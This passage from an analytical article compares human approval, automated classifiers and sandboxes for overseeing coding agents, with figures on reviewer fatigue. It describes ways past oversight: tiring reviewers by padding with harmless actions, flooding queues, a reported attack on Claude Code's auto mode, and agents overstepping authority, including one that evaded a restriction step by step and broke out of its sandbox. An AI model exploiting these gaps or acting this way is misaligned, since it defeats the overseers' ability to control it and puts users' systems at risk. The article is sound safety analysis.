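DeCCaF limits how many cases each analyst handles, but its analysts judge their last case as well as their first. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) let accuracy change with workload. Their system, FALCON, counts the cases a person has handled. The simulated person's accuracy rises during a short warm-up, then falls along an S-shaped curve towards a floor. On one of their example curves, applied to a session of 200 images, accuracy starts at 90%, peaks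 at 100% after 10 cases, and falls to 85% by the 75th and about 72% by the 100th.

With such a curve, sending the person an easy image now makes them less accurate on a hard one later. Zhang and colleagues train FALCON by reinforcement learning to take this into account. They reward correct answers and penalise the system when the person's share of the work leaves a set range. The range has a lower limit, so FALCON can't meet its workload target by never asking the person. On a set of photographs in 100 categories, the model alone was right 65% of the time. The simulated people's accuracy peaked at 80% to 100% but could fall to between 40% and 50%, at which point asking them lowered average accuracy.

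FALCON was more accurate than four earlier methods on all four image collections, at every division of work between person and model. But the test favored FALCON, because the earlier methods assume that people don't tire, while the simulated people in the test tired just as FALCON assumes, with no recovery during a session. The experiment supports accounting for fatigue if reviewers tire, but it can't show how quickly real reviewers tire or how much a break would help.

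### Moving the threshold with the queue

Wang and Rachev replace the fixed cost of a question with one that changes as the queue grows. In their model, cases arrive at random, each with a risk score *s* between 0 and 1. The system can decide a case automatically, at an expected cost that increases with *s*, or send it to a team of reviewers for a fixed fee. It should escalate when

cost of deciding automatically ≥ fee + *V*(*q* + 1) − *V*(*q*).

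Here *q* is the number of cases already with the reviewers, and *V*(*q*) is the expected total future cost from that point. The difference *V*(*q* + 1) − *V*(*q*), which Wang and Rachev call the "shadow price of capacity", is what one more case in the queue adds to that cost. It has the same role as *w* × *t* in the rule above, but it changes whenever a case arrives or a review is finished.

They prove that the best threshold never falls as the queue gets longer, so a team that can look at doubtful cases when idle should see only the worst when busy. If the model becomes less reliable, for instance because fraudsters change their methods, each automatic decision is riskier, which is a reason to escalate more. But the operator can also expect more escalations soon, which makes reviewers' time more valuable and is a reason to escalate less. Their proof that the threshold falls when the model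 gets worse assumes that the first effect is stronger.

Their simulation of a content moderation team gives some idea of how large these effects are. Ten cases arrive per minute, the fee is 2, and an automatic decision costs 50*s*² on average when the model is working well and 100*s*² when it is not. The table combines those figures with two invented shadow prices, one for a short queue and one for a long one.

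| Shadow price | Threshold, reliable model | Escalations per minute | Threshold, unreliable model | Escalations per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 (short queue) | 0.30 | 4.2 | 0.21 | 6.3 |
| 10.5 (long queue) | 0.50 | 1.1 | 0.35 | 3.1 |

The team's five reviewers each handle 1.2 cases a minute, or 6 in total (Wang and Rachev give 7.5, which appears to be a slip). With a short queue and an unreliable model, 6.3 cases a minute would go to review, slightly more than the team can handle. The queue would lengthen, which would raise the shadow price and push the threshold up again when the model most needed checking.

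The assumption behind the second proof is also stricter than it looks. When the model gets worse, the cost of automatic decisions must rise at least as much as the shadow price does, for every risk score including zero. In the simulation, a case with a score of zero has zero cost however reliable the model is, so the assumption holds only if the shadow price never rises when the model gets worse. The thresholds that Wang and Rachev computed do fall, so the conclusion can hold where the proof doesn't apply, but operators have no guarantee that it will.

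If the threshold rises with the queue, an operator can no longer guarantee that no action above risk *x* runs without approval. The operator can restore that guarantee by setting a ceiling above which every case goes to a person and letting the threshold move only below it. The team then has a minimum amount of review to do, however busy it is. Suppose the ceiling sends 3 cases a minute to review when the model is reliable and 9 when it isn't. In the simulation the model is unreliable 20% of the time, so the average is 4.2 cases a minute, which is manageable for a team that can handle 6. Each unreliable spell lasts about five minutes and leaves roughly 15 extra cases, which the team can clear in the next five minutes.

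If the model were unreliable 60% of the time, the average would be 6.6 a minute. Wang and Rachev prove that no policy can then be both safe and stable, because either the queue grows without limit or some cases above the ceiling go through unreviewed. They tell managers in this position to stop adjusting thresholds and either hire more reviewers or accept fewer cases.

Wang and Rachev also report that moving the threshold cut total costs by 55% compared with a fixed one. This overstates the benefit, because the fixed threshold left a team of five reviewers almost idle, with an average of only 0.22 cases at any time, while 41% of outcomes counted as severe errors. A better fixed threshold would surely have used them more. A fairer comparison is with a policy that responded to the queue but not to the model's reliability. Responding to both cut total costs by only about 4%, but it reduced severe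 errors from 4.65% to 2.54%. Wang and Rachev assume throughout that reviewers never make mistakes, however long the queue.

### A simulation in which reviewing everything is worse

Turan applies the idea of a tiring reviewer to AI agents. Of the 125 test actions, Turan labeled 42 safe, 52 in need of approval and 31 that should be blocked. Under Turan's penalties, the best policy with a perfect reviewer was to escalate almost everything, because the detector could catch every dangerous action only by flagging nearly every safe one too.

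Turan then lets the reviewer's catch rate depend on *ℓ*, the number of actions escalated so far:

*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*)).

The reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first *C* reviews. The catch rate then falls by two percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20%. If *C* is 25, the reviewer catches 60% of dangerous actions at the 45th review and 20% from the 65th onwards. "Danger let through" in the next table combines the dangerous actions that the detector never escalated with those that the reviewer approved.

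| Reviews before the reviewer tires (*C*) | Best escalation rate | Danger let through at that rate | Danger let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each row, escalating every action lets through more danger than escalating about two-thirds of them. But these results come from a simulation, and Turan states that their shape follows directly from the assumed fatigue function. No human reviewers took part, and the majority verdict of the three language-model personas matched Turan's own labels on only 74% of the actions.

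The best escalation rates don't transfer to real work either. Two-thirds of the actions in Turan's simulation are dangerous, compared with one in 10,000 at the imaginary company described earlier, where escalating 64% of actions would mean 64,000 reviews a day. But the simulation does isolate the disagreement between the two views. With the same actions, detector and penalties, it is best to escalate nearly everything if the reviewer is perfect, but fewer actions if the reviewer tires.

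The order in which reviewers see actions also matters. If the reviewer with *C* = 25 saw all 83 dangerous actions first, the formula implies that a little over a third would get through even with everything escalated, fewer than at the best rate in the table. No detector could sort that well, and an agent's actions arrive one at a time. But where requests can wait, as in a shared queue, showing the riskiest first may help as much as sending fewer.

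An attacker could also tire the reviewer by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. Turan simulates this with *C* set to 25. When the system escalated 88% of routine actions, adding 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40% chance of approval. With a higher threshold that escalated only 26%, the attack always failed until the attacker added about 100 harmless actions, and its success rate peaked at about 80% with around 250. These figures cover only attacks that reach the reviewer, and a malicious action that scored below the higher threshold would run without review.

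An attacker could also exploit a threshold that rises with the queue by filling the queue with harmless requests until a dangerous action no longer needs approval. The fixed ceiling described above would limit the damage to actions that score below it.

### When staffing decides how much danger to accept

Critics of a review budget object that it makes the tolerable level of danger depend on staffing. Suppose the company with 300 minutes of review cuts staff and has only 200. Under the capacity rule, it stops reviewing the remaining class A cases and fits the rest into the day. No queue builds up and nobody is overworked, so a manager who checked only whether reviewers were keeping up would not notice that review now prevents $4,000 of losses instead of $5,000.

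Supporters of a budget can reply that the same calculation exposes the mistake. At $100 an hour, a reviewer-minute costs $1.67, and when the company has 300 minutes, another minute would prevent $10 of losses. Cutting 100 minutes saves the company $167 and loses it $1,000. It was understaffed even before the cut, because the 600 minutes needed to review everything would cost about $1,000 and prevent $2,000 of losses. The rule allocates whatever time there is, and the company can use *w* to decide whether to buy more.

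A company can also decide how much risk to accept before considering how many reviewers it has, as with Wang and Rachev's ceiling. If more cases exceed the ceiling than the team can review, the company hires reviewers or runs fewer agents. Refinery designers face a similar problem when more alarms need a response than one operator can handle. Deleting some of those alarms would bring the number within the operator's limit without making the plant safer, so the designers need to add a second operator or equipment that responds automatically.

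The system can also refuse an action that no one has reviewed. With 300 minutes of review time, the company leaves ten class A cases unreviewed. Each has an expected loss of at least $100, since a review can't save more than is at risk. If refusing one would cost less than that in lost work, the system should refuse it. For a class C action with an expected loss of a dollar or two, refusing would often cost more than letting it run.

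These replies work only if *L* includes everyone's losses. A company might count a leaked customer record as a $1 loss when it costs the customer $20. It would then put such cases in class C and leave them unreviewed, and *w* would give it no reason to hire anyone. The critics are right in that case, and the ceiling has to come from outside the company, such as from a regulator or a customer with the power to insist on it.

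## The case for taking routine approvals away from people

People still have to answer routine requests even when escalation is matched to reviewer capacity. Some engineers would take these requests away from people. One option is to give routine approvals to an automated reviewer, much as some breast-screening programs let a model decide how many radiologists read a scan. Another is to restrict what the agent can reach, so that few actions could do enough damage to need approval. This usually means running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to files and the network. Claude Code's auto mode relies mainly on an automated reviewer, while OpenAI's coding agent Codex runs in a sandbox and uses an automated reviewer for actions that would cross the sandbox's boundary.

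### How auto mode decides

When a user enters auto mode, Claude Code first sets aside standing rules that would let almost any code run, such as a rule allowing every Python command. Otherwise the most dangerous commands would skip the check. Anthropic concedes that its list of such rules is incomplete. Each action the agent proposes then goes through up to four steps:

1. Claude Code allows some actions without a check. These include reading and searching files, commands that match the user's narrower rules, and edits to files inside the project, which the user can inspect later through version control.
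2. Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project, goes to a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block it. In a fast first stage, the classifier answers only yes or no, under an instruction to "err on the side of blocking".
3. If the first stage flags the action, the classifier reads the same material again and reasons step by step before answering. If this slower stage clears the action, it runs.
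4. If the slower stage also blocks the action, Claude Code returns the refusal and the reason to the agent, which should look for a safer way and not work around the block. After 3 blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code turns to a person. A background script has nobody to ask, so Claude Code ends the process.

The classifier checks whether each action breaks any of more than twenty default rules, such as those against destroying data, sending it outside the company or disabling security logs. It then looks for evidence that the user authorized the action. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to cancel "my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The rules block this because the job might belong to someone else.

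The classifier judges authorization from the user's messages and the agent's actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations or the output of its tools, because an explanation could sway it toward a bad decision and an attacker could plant instructions in a web page or file. When Anthropic included both, the classifier did worse on its test of unauthorized actions. Leaving them out means the classifier can't tell whether an agent looked up a job number or made it up.

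By November 2026, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), though background scripts still started in Manual mode.

### Why a cheap retry makes false alarms tolerable

When a person handles every flag, each false alarm takes a few minutes of attention. In auto mode, it usually leads to one retry by the agent. The imaginary company described earlier needed about 50 hours a day to review roughly 1,000 harmless actions. If its agents instead spent 20 seconds finding another route after each block, the same false alarms would take about 5.5 hours of computing time and no reviewer time.

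Retries matter even more in long sessions. If an agent takes 500 actions that need checking and the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.996⁵⁰⁰, or about 87%. If every block ended the session, only 13% of such sessions would finish. With retries, the agent has to try another approach about twice per session. False alarms alone would rarely bring in a person, because at that rate an agent would need about 5,000 checked actions to reach 20 blocks. They may come in clusters, though, when an agent keeps needing the same blocked command.

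Retries also give a dangerous action more chances to get through. Suppose the classifier misses 17% of dangerous actions and an agent tries three versions of one. If the three verdicts were independent, the chance that at least one version ran would be 1 − 0.83³, or 43%. The real figure would probably be lower, because verdicts on similar actions are likely to agree more often than independent ones would. The design still depends on the agent accepting a refusal.

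The number of blocks is weak evidence of how many were correct. In *Running auto mode in production* (2026), a set of customer stories on Anthropic's site, Vorwerck reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a denial, and takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But with a 0.4% false-alarm rate, about 10% of sessions with only 26 checked actions would include a denial even if nothing dangerous happened.

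### What the classifier misses

In Anthropic's March 2026 tests, described earlier, the second stage cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. It therefore released about 95% of the harmless actions it re-examined and about 11% of the dangerous ones.

The 52 dangerous actions in those tests were real "overeager" ones, in which an agent went beyond what its user had approved. The sample is small, and the classifier may do worse in real work. Anthropic took the actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the sample contains none that everyone overlooked.

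In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every fix it found had drawbacks that outweighed its benefits.

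Vague requests make such mistakes more likely. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests that left the target, extent or risk of the work unclear. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have blocked, partly because its classifier doesn't check edits inside the project, which made up 37% of all the actions that changed anything. Among the 160 actions it did check, the classifier still missed 70% of those it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 32% of the others. Ji and colleagues stress that these requests differ from the real traffic Anthropic tested, so the two sets of results don't conflict.

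Users can reduce the ambiguity by stating what the agent may do. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turned off permission checks and gave agents harmless tasks, such as tidying a folder that held the only backup of some passwords. In the paired scenarios, Claude Code never overstepped its authority when the request spelled it out, but did so 17.1% of the time without that text.

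Their results also give some support for having agents ask more often. Agents overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs in three products that let them continue without asking, compared with 0.2% to 4.5% in OpenHands, which asks first. The products differ in other ways too, but if agents stop asking, an automated reviewer may have more dangerous actions to catch.

A clear request isn't enough to judge a command whose text doesn't show what it will do. For example, `make clean` follows instructions in a project file, so it might delete only temporary files in one project and the source code as well in another. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, a system that runs each command in a sandbox before deciding whether to approve it. Caper saves a copy of the agent's environment, runs the command with the network off, and records which files it changed, which protected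 files it read and which connections it attempted. A model then compares this record with the user's request. If the model approves the command, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise, Caper restores the saved copy and gives the agent a reason.

Wu and colleagues used two sets of tasks. One had 682 programming requests that an agent could easily carry out in a harmful way. The other had 102 requests to run a tool that secretly damaged a file. Each of these was paired with a harmless case that had the same request and command.

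| Approval method | Harmful outcomes, 682 requests | Harmful outcomes, 102 hidden dangers | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper in the researchers' own program | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Wu and colleagues ran auto mode's classifier on an OpenAI model and used another company's model as the agent, so these figures don't measure the product as Anthropic ships it. The agent without approvals also ran in different software, which may explain some of its difference from auto mode. The comparison within Claude Code is fairer because Wu and colleagues changed only the approval step.

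Without the record of effects, Caper's approver blocked 62% of the harmless twins and let through more harm (17.6%, compared with 7.8% with the record). The record reduced both false alarms and missed harm, as adding pressure sensors and requiring two of three to agree does in a refinery.

### Later changes and hostile tests

Before making auto mode the default in August 2026, Anthropic gave the classifier more information, such as whether code is going somewhere public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. It also added a category of actions that the classifier should never approve, including sending secrets outside the company. To take one of these actions, a user must leave auto mode or run the command personally. In tests by the safety company Apollo Research, auto mode missed 12% of synthetic attacks before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterward.

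Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode. The attempts were ten repeats each of 72 scenarios, so if repeats of a scenario tend to end the same way, the true success rate could still be as high as about 4%. The test is also weak evidence of what auto mode adds, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Claude models with no permission checks.

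The same test gives better evidence for a competitor's automated reviewer. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had full access to the machine, 19% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 5.8% when Codex's reviewer checked its actions. OpenAI has since released a newer version of that reviewer.

Later in August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger claimed an 80% success rate for an attack on auto mode, as the software developer Simon Willison reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026). A low average miss rate gives little protection if an attacker can find one method that works and reuse it. In a few of Rehberger's runs, Claude detected the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the attempt, a false alarm that did far more harm than forcing a retry.

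### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared auto mode with manual approval in real work from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that allow this use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm, from 0 to 10, and for how clearly the user had asked for the action. Harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested reached a severity of 7 or more, a level that includes deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

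Users chose their own mode, so the difference may come from the work they did rather than from worse manual review. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks each action by hand when he works on production systems. If many people do the same, manual sessions will include more work in which a mistake could reach a severity of 7.

The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions only, and Anthropic doesn't report how often it flagged each kind of session. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, serious harm would appear in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, and auto mode would look slightly worse. But an auto mode session may contain more work, which would make a comparison by session unfair to auto mode. A model did the grading, and Anthropic, which sells the product, published the result.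 The comparison gives some reason to doubt that auto mode is much worse than ordinary manual approval, but it can't show that switching modes would cut serious harm by more than half.

### Codex's reviewer at the sandbox boundary

By default, Codex runs in a sandbox where it can read files, edit files in chosen folders and run local commands, but can't use the network. It must ask to do anything more, and in Auto-review mode a second agent reviews the request in place of the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

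The next table applies these proportions to the imaginary company's 100,000 actions a day, with three minutes for each human review.

| Arrangement | Requests to people per day | Review time per day |
|---|---|---|
| People approve every action | 100,000 | 5,000 hours |
| Sandbox, with people approving exceptions | 7,200 | 360 hours |
| Sandbox, with an automated reviewer for exceptions | 30 | 1.5 hours |

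The sandbox accounts for most of the reduction, but alone it would still leave enough requests to occupy 45 full-time reviewers. Trębacz and colleagues caution that the proportions vary with the work and the sandbox's settings.

OpenAI doesn't publish a false-alarm rate for Auto-review, but it reports that Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved. The other 0.9% would all be false alarms if the users had always been right, but some may have been dangerous requests that a tired user approved. Refusals amount to 0.07% of all actions, including those inside the sandbox. Neither figure is directly comparable with Anthropic's 0.4%, because the two companies send different actions to their reviewers.

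In OpenAI's tests, Auto-review caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. That is higher than the 83% of real ones that auto mode caught, but the tests may not have been equally hard.

The two reviewers also receive different information. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, its reviewer gets tool output and the agent's messages to the user, both of which Anthropic withholds from its reviewer. This gives OpenAI's reviewer more context for judging a request, but also more material that could mislead it. OpenAI's testers found cases in which they could mislead the reviewer into approving commands.

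Codex stops the agent's current turn after 3 refusals in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews. The second limit covers only recent reviews, so occasional false alarms don't add up over a long session as they do under Claude Code's limit of 20.

Both reviewers judge one action at a time, so they can miss harm that builds up over many steps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, built to work alone for long periods, whose steps each looked acceptable but together got around a restriction. OpenAI paused internal access to the model and built a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions. If the monitor finds signs that the model is bypassing a limit, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

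This is human escalation again, but for whole sessions instead of single commands. A false alarm now holds up the work until someone responds, so the argument that retrying is easy doesn't apply. OpenAI doesn't give a false-alarm rate for the monitor. It deliberately made the first version conservative and has since tuned the monitor to interrupt less. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low-severity.

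### The case for firm limits

Willison doubts that a model's judgment can protect an agent from attack. In *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), he argues that such protections are inherently unpredictable and says he would prefer a sandbox that restricts files and network connections by fixed rules. In August, Anthropic reported that auto mode had blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in its study of paid testers. Willison accepted that this was better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that the other 11% would still have run. If an agent attempted 20 such commands and the verdicts were independent, the chance that at least one ran would be about 90%.

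A sandbox with no network connection stops every attempt to send data out, even one that looks innocent, as long as the boundary holds. In the cost rule, an automated reviewer lowers the chance that a harmful action runs, whereas a sandbox lowers *L*, the loss if it does. Willison has also explored a design in which the agent stays outside the sandbox and only the code it executes runs inside.

A sandbox does not always contain the agent. During internal use, OpenAI's long-running model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and got out, where earlier models had given up. A sandbox also does little to protect what is inside it, so an agent can still delete the project it is working on. Wu and colleagues note that most of the harms in their tests would never reach Codex's reviewer because they happen within the workspace.

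The larger practical objection is upkeep. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation. Trębacz and colleagues report that many of the requests a sandbox blocks are mundane. Frustrated users switch to full access, where the environment enforces no limits, or write exceptions so broad that the sandbox restricts very little. People can therefore end up turning off a strict sandbox, just as they do a tiresome approval prompt.

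OpenAI advises users whose agents ask for approval too often to adjust the boundary before making the reviewer more lenient. They can add a folder the agent regularly needs, or allow a precise command such as `cargo test` instead of every command that begins with `python`. If writing an exception takes 15 minutes and each human review takes three, the exception saves time from the sixth request onward. Exceptions are therefore worth writing for recurring needs, while an automated reviewer is more useful for one-off requests.

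### What is left for people to approve

Even Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The cost rule gives a rough idea of where to draw the line. Let *m* be the share of harmful actions that the automated reviewer misses and *r* the share of those misses that a person would catch. A human review after the automated one is worthwhile when

*m* × *p* × *r* × *L* > *c*.

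Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful and a human review costs $5. Without an automated reviewer, a person who catches every harmful action is worth the cost if such an action would lose more than $50,000. With an automated reviewer that misses 17% of harmful actions, the threshold rises to about $294,000, because the person adds value only by catching those misses. The paid testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If the person catches the same share of the misses, the threshold rises to about $2.2 million. On these figures, a company should leave routine coding to the automated reviewer and ask a person about changes to systems like its main customer database.

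A person might do better than 13.6% on the actions that auto mode misses, because the classifier's most common mistake is misjudging what the user authorized. The user knows what they meant, but that helps only if they read the approval request.

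## Do frequent requests make reviewers miss real dangers?

The case for frequent escalation depends on people reading the fiftieth request as carefully as the first. The simulations by Turan and by Zhang and colleagues don't test whether this happens, because both assumed that reviewers become less careful as requests accumulate. The evidence on real people comes mostly from hospitals and from one large test of people using a coding agent. Reviewers clearly miss a great deal, but the evidence that the number of requests is the reason is much weaker.

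### Tiredness, habituation and expectation

A reviewer may approve a dangerous command because of fatigue or habituation. Fatigue reduces attention after hours of work and eases with rest. Habituation is a weakening response to something that keeps recurring. A developer who has seen the same approval box 200 times may click before reading it, even first thing in the morning, though a box that looked different might still get their attention.

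The reviewer may also have drawn a reasonable conclusion from experience. At the imaginary company described earlier, only 9 of about 1,009 daily flags are real, so a reviewer who expects the next flag to be false will be right more than 99% of the time. This expectation depends on precision (the share of flags that are real), not the number of requests. A reviewer who got ten flags a day, all false, would also learn to distrust them. One who got 200 a day, half of them real, might end the day exhausted but would have no reason to stop reading them.

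The right fix depends on why reviewers miss real dangers. Breaks help reviewers who are tired, and varying the prompt's appearance may help those who are habituated to it. If reviewers have come to expect false alarms, the operator needs a more precise detector, because neither of the other fixes gives them a reason to expect the next flag to be real.

### Losing the ability to tell, or the willingness to stop

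Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate how well a person can tell two things apart from how readily they give one of the two answers. Suppose each request gives the reviewer an impression of danger, *x*. For harmless actions, *x* varies around 0, and for dangerous ones it varies around a higher value, *d′*. Both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The reviewer refuses when *x* is above a criterion, *k*. Then

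reviewer catch rate = Φ(*d′* − *k*)

share of harmless actions refused = Φ(−*k*)

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. A higher *d′* means better discrimination, and a higher *k* means more reluctance to say "stop".

Suppose a reviewer starts a session by refusing 17% of dangerous commands and 1% of harmless ones, and later refuses only 5% of the dangerous ones. The reviewer could now need stronger signs of danger before refusing (a higher *k*) or be worse at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones (a lower *d′*).

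| Reviewer | Dangerous refused | Harmless refused | *d′* | *k* | Harmless refused if the reviewer had to stop half the dangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 17% | 1% | 1.37 | 2.33 | 8.5% |
| Late, more reluctant | 5% | 0.13% | 1.37 | 3.02 | 8.5% |
| Late, worse at telling | 5% | 1% | 0.68 | 2.33 | 25% |

The reluctant reviewer and the reviewer who can no longer tell dangerous actions from harmless ones both have a catch rate of 5%, so the operator can only distinguish the two problems by looking at refusals of harmless actions. A manager can fully restore the reluctant reviewer's performance by asking them to be stricter. Asking the same of the other reviewer would produce about three times as many needless refusals, and that person needs rest, training or a clearer approval screen instead.

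The theory also gives the best criterion. If a share *p* of requests are dangerous, the reviewer should refuse when the evidence favors danger by odds of more than

((1 − *p*) / *p*) × (cost of a needless refusal / cost of a missed danger).

At the imaginary company, the first term is about 111. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the reviewer should refuse only when the evidence favors danger by at least 111 to 1. But if missing a danger is 1,000 times as bad as refusing needlessly, the reviewer should refuse even when the evidence favors harmlessness by as much as 9 to 1. A reviewer who has become reluctant to refuse because most flags are false may therefore be judging the odds correctly but underestimating the harm of a missed danger. This is especially likely if refusing delays the reviewer's own work while the employer or a customer bears the loss from a leak.

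All this assumes that the reviewer reads every request. Someone who approves most requests without reading them would refuse fewer dangerous and harmless commands, by the same proportion. In the example, refusals of harmless commands would fall from 1% to about 0.3%. An analyst could mistake this effect of not reading for a mixture of reluctance to refuse and a poorer ability to tell the two kinds of command apart.

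### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

The best direct evidence on approval prompts is Anthropic's study of paid testers, in which each person faced one clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not which behavior it measured, and nothing dangerous ran if they approved the command. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode's classifier.

Anthropic reports overall rates of 13.6% for people and 89% for the classifier. It also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people refused only 6 that the classifier had allowed.

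| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, people and the classifier stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, which is only 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier stopped alone. People refused 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, or about 5%. If their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, they would have refused about 16. The earlier calculation of when to add human review to an automated one assumed that people would catch 13.6% of the classifier's misses. At 5%, the loss at stake would have to be about $5.7 million, instead of $2.2 million, for human review to be worth adding.

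Six is a small number, though, and these misses differ from the classifier's usual mistakes, which are about what the user authorized. A tester with no project of their own could not easily correct a mistake about authorization.

The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. If the prompts caused this decline, it is a strong argument for sending reviewers fewer requests. In a session of 100 requests with dangers spread evenly, a reviewer who catches 17% of dangers in the first 50 requests and 5% in the rest stops 11% overall. If the system sent only the riskiest 50 requests, the reviewer would stop more dangers as long as those 50 contained at least 65% of the dangers, which most useful detectors could manage.

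But Anthropic doesn't say that it assigned session length at random, and each tester saw only one dangerous command, so nobody measured the same person early and late in a session. People who click quickly get through more prompts, and this selection alone could produce the whole decline. Suppose 60% of testers are careful and refuse 25% of dangerous commands, the other 40% are hasty and refuse 5%, and nobody changes during the session. The average refusal rate would be 17% early on, and it would be 5% later if only the hasty testers reached their fiftieth prompt.

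Even if the decline in catch rate is real, it explains only a small share of the missed dangers. Testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands early in the session, before many requests had accumulated, whereas Turan's simulated reviewer starts by catching everything. Without the decline, the testers' overall catch rate would have been about 17% instead of 13.6%. Some testers may have brought the habit of clicking "approve" from their ordinary work, and others may not have understood the command. Sending them fewer requests that day would not have helped much with either problem.

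Anthropic doesn't report how often testers refused harmless commands, so the results can't show whether testers were reluctant to refuse or poor at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones. A repeat of the study could easily distinguish the two. If each tester saw 20 harmless prompts, there would be about 21,000 decisions. With the figures in the example above, reviewers who kept refusing 1% of harmless commands would refuse about 210 times, while reviewers who had become more reluctant to refuse would do so only about 27 times.

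### What users' approval rates reveal

In Anthropic's figures from ordinary use, users approve 97% of permission prompts. This seems to suggest inattention but doesn't prove it, since careful reviewers would also approve nearly everything. Users may refuse most of the other 3% for reasons other than danger, such as a command that would take too long.

The comparison with plans is more informative. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, a higher rate than for commands, so they don't approve everything the agent shows them. Anthropic treats the gap as a sign that people scrutinize plans more. That may well be right, but plans also give people more to disagree with. A developer can reject a safe plan because it uses the wrong library, but rarely has a reason to reject a command that lists the files in a folder. The gap would be good evidence of inattention to commands only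 if plans and commands deserved rejection equally often.

A quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts bypassed. Too many prompts may be one reason, but some of those users may be working in isolated containers. Their choices also affect the approval rate. If careless users are the first to switch prompts off, the people who still see them are more careful than average. If users switch prompts off mainly for safe work, the remaining prompts are riskier than average, which makes a 97% approval rate more worrying.

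### How nurses respond to alarms

Hospitals have long worried about "alarm fatigue." *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) describes a patient at a prestigious US medical center whose monitor gave several low heart rate alarms before a cardiac arrest. Nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing them, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the patient's death.

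Drew and colleagues recorded all 2,558,760 monitor alarms, including silent text messages, in five adult intensive care units over 31 days. Audible alarms came to 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. Specialists judged 12,671 alarms for six heart-rhythm problems and found that 88.8% were false. One patient, whose weak heart signal the monitor misread, accounted for 45% of the alarms they judged, so the average is a poor guide to a typical bed.

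These figures show that nurses had good reason to expect false alarms, but they don't show how nurses responded, because the researchers measured only the alarms. The share of alarms that were true also varied a lot by type. Only 3% of the alarms for a slow ventricular rhythm were true, compared with 68% of those for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart stops pumping blood. A nurse who learned to respond less to the first type would be using experience well, but would put patients at risk by also becoming slower to respond to the second.

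For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 children for a total of 210 hours, with half of the sessions in intensive care and half on an ordinary ward. When a potentially critical alarm sounded while no clinician was in the room, they timed how long the nurse took to come in or look through a window or door. They compared this time with the number of "nonactionable" alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours. A nonactionable alarm needs no intervention, even if the monitor's reading is correct.

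| Unit | Nonactionable alarms in previous two hours | Alarms timed | Half answered within | Three-quarters answered within |
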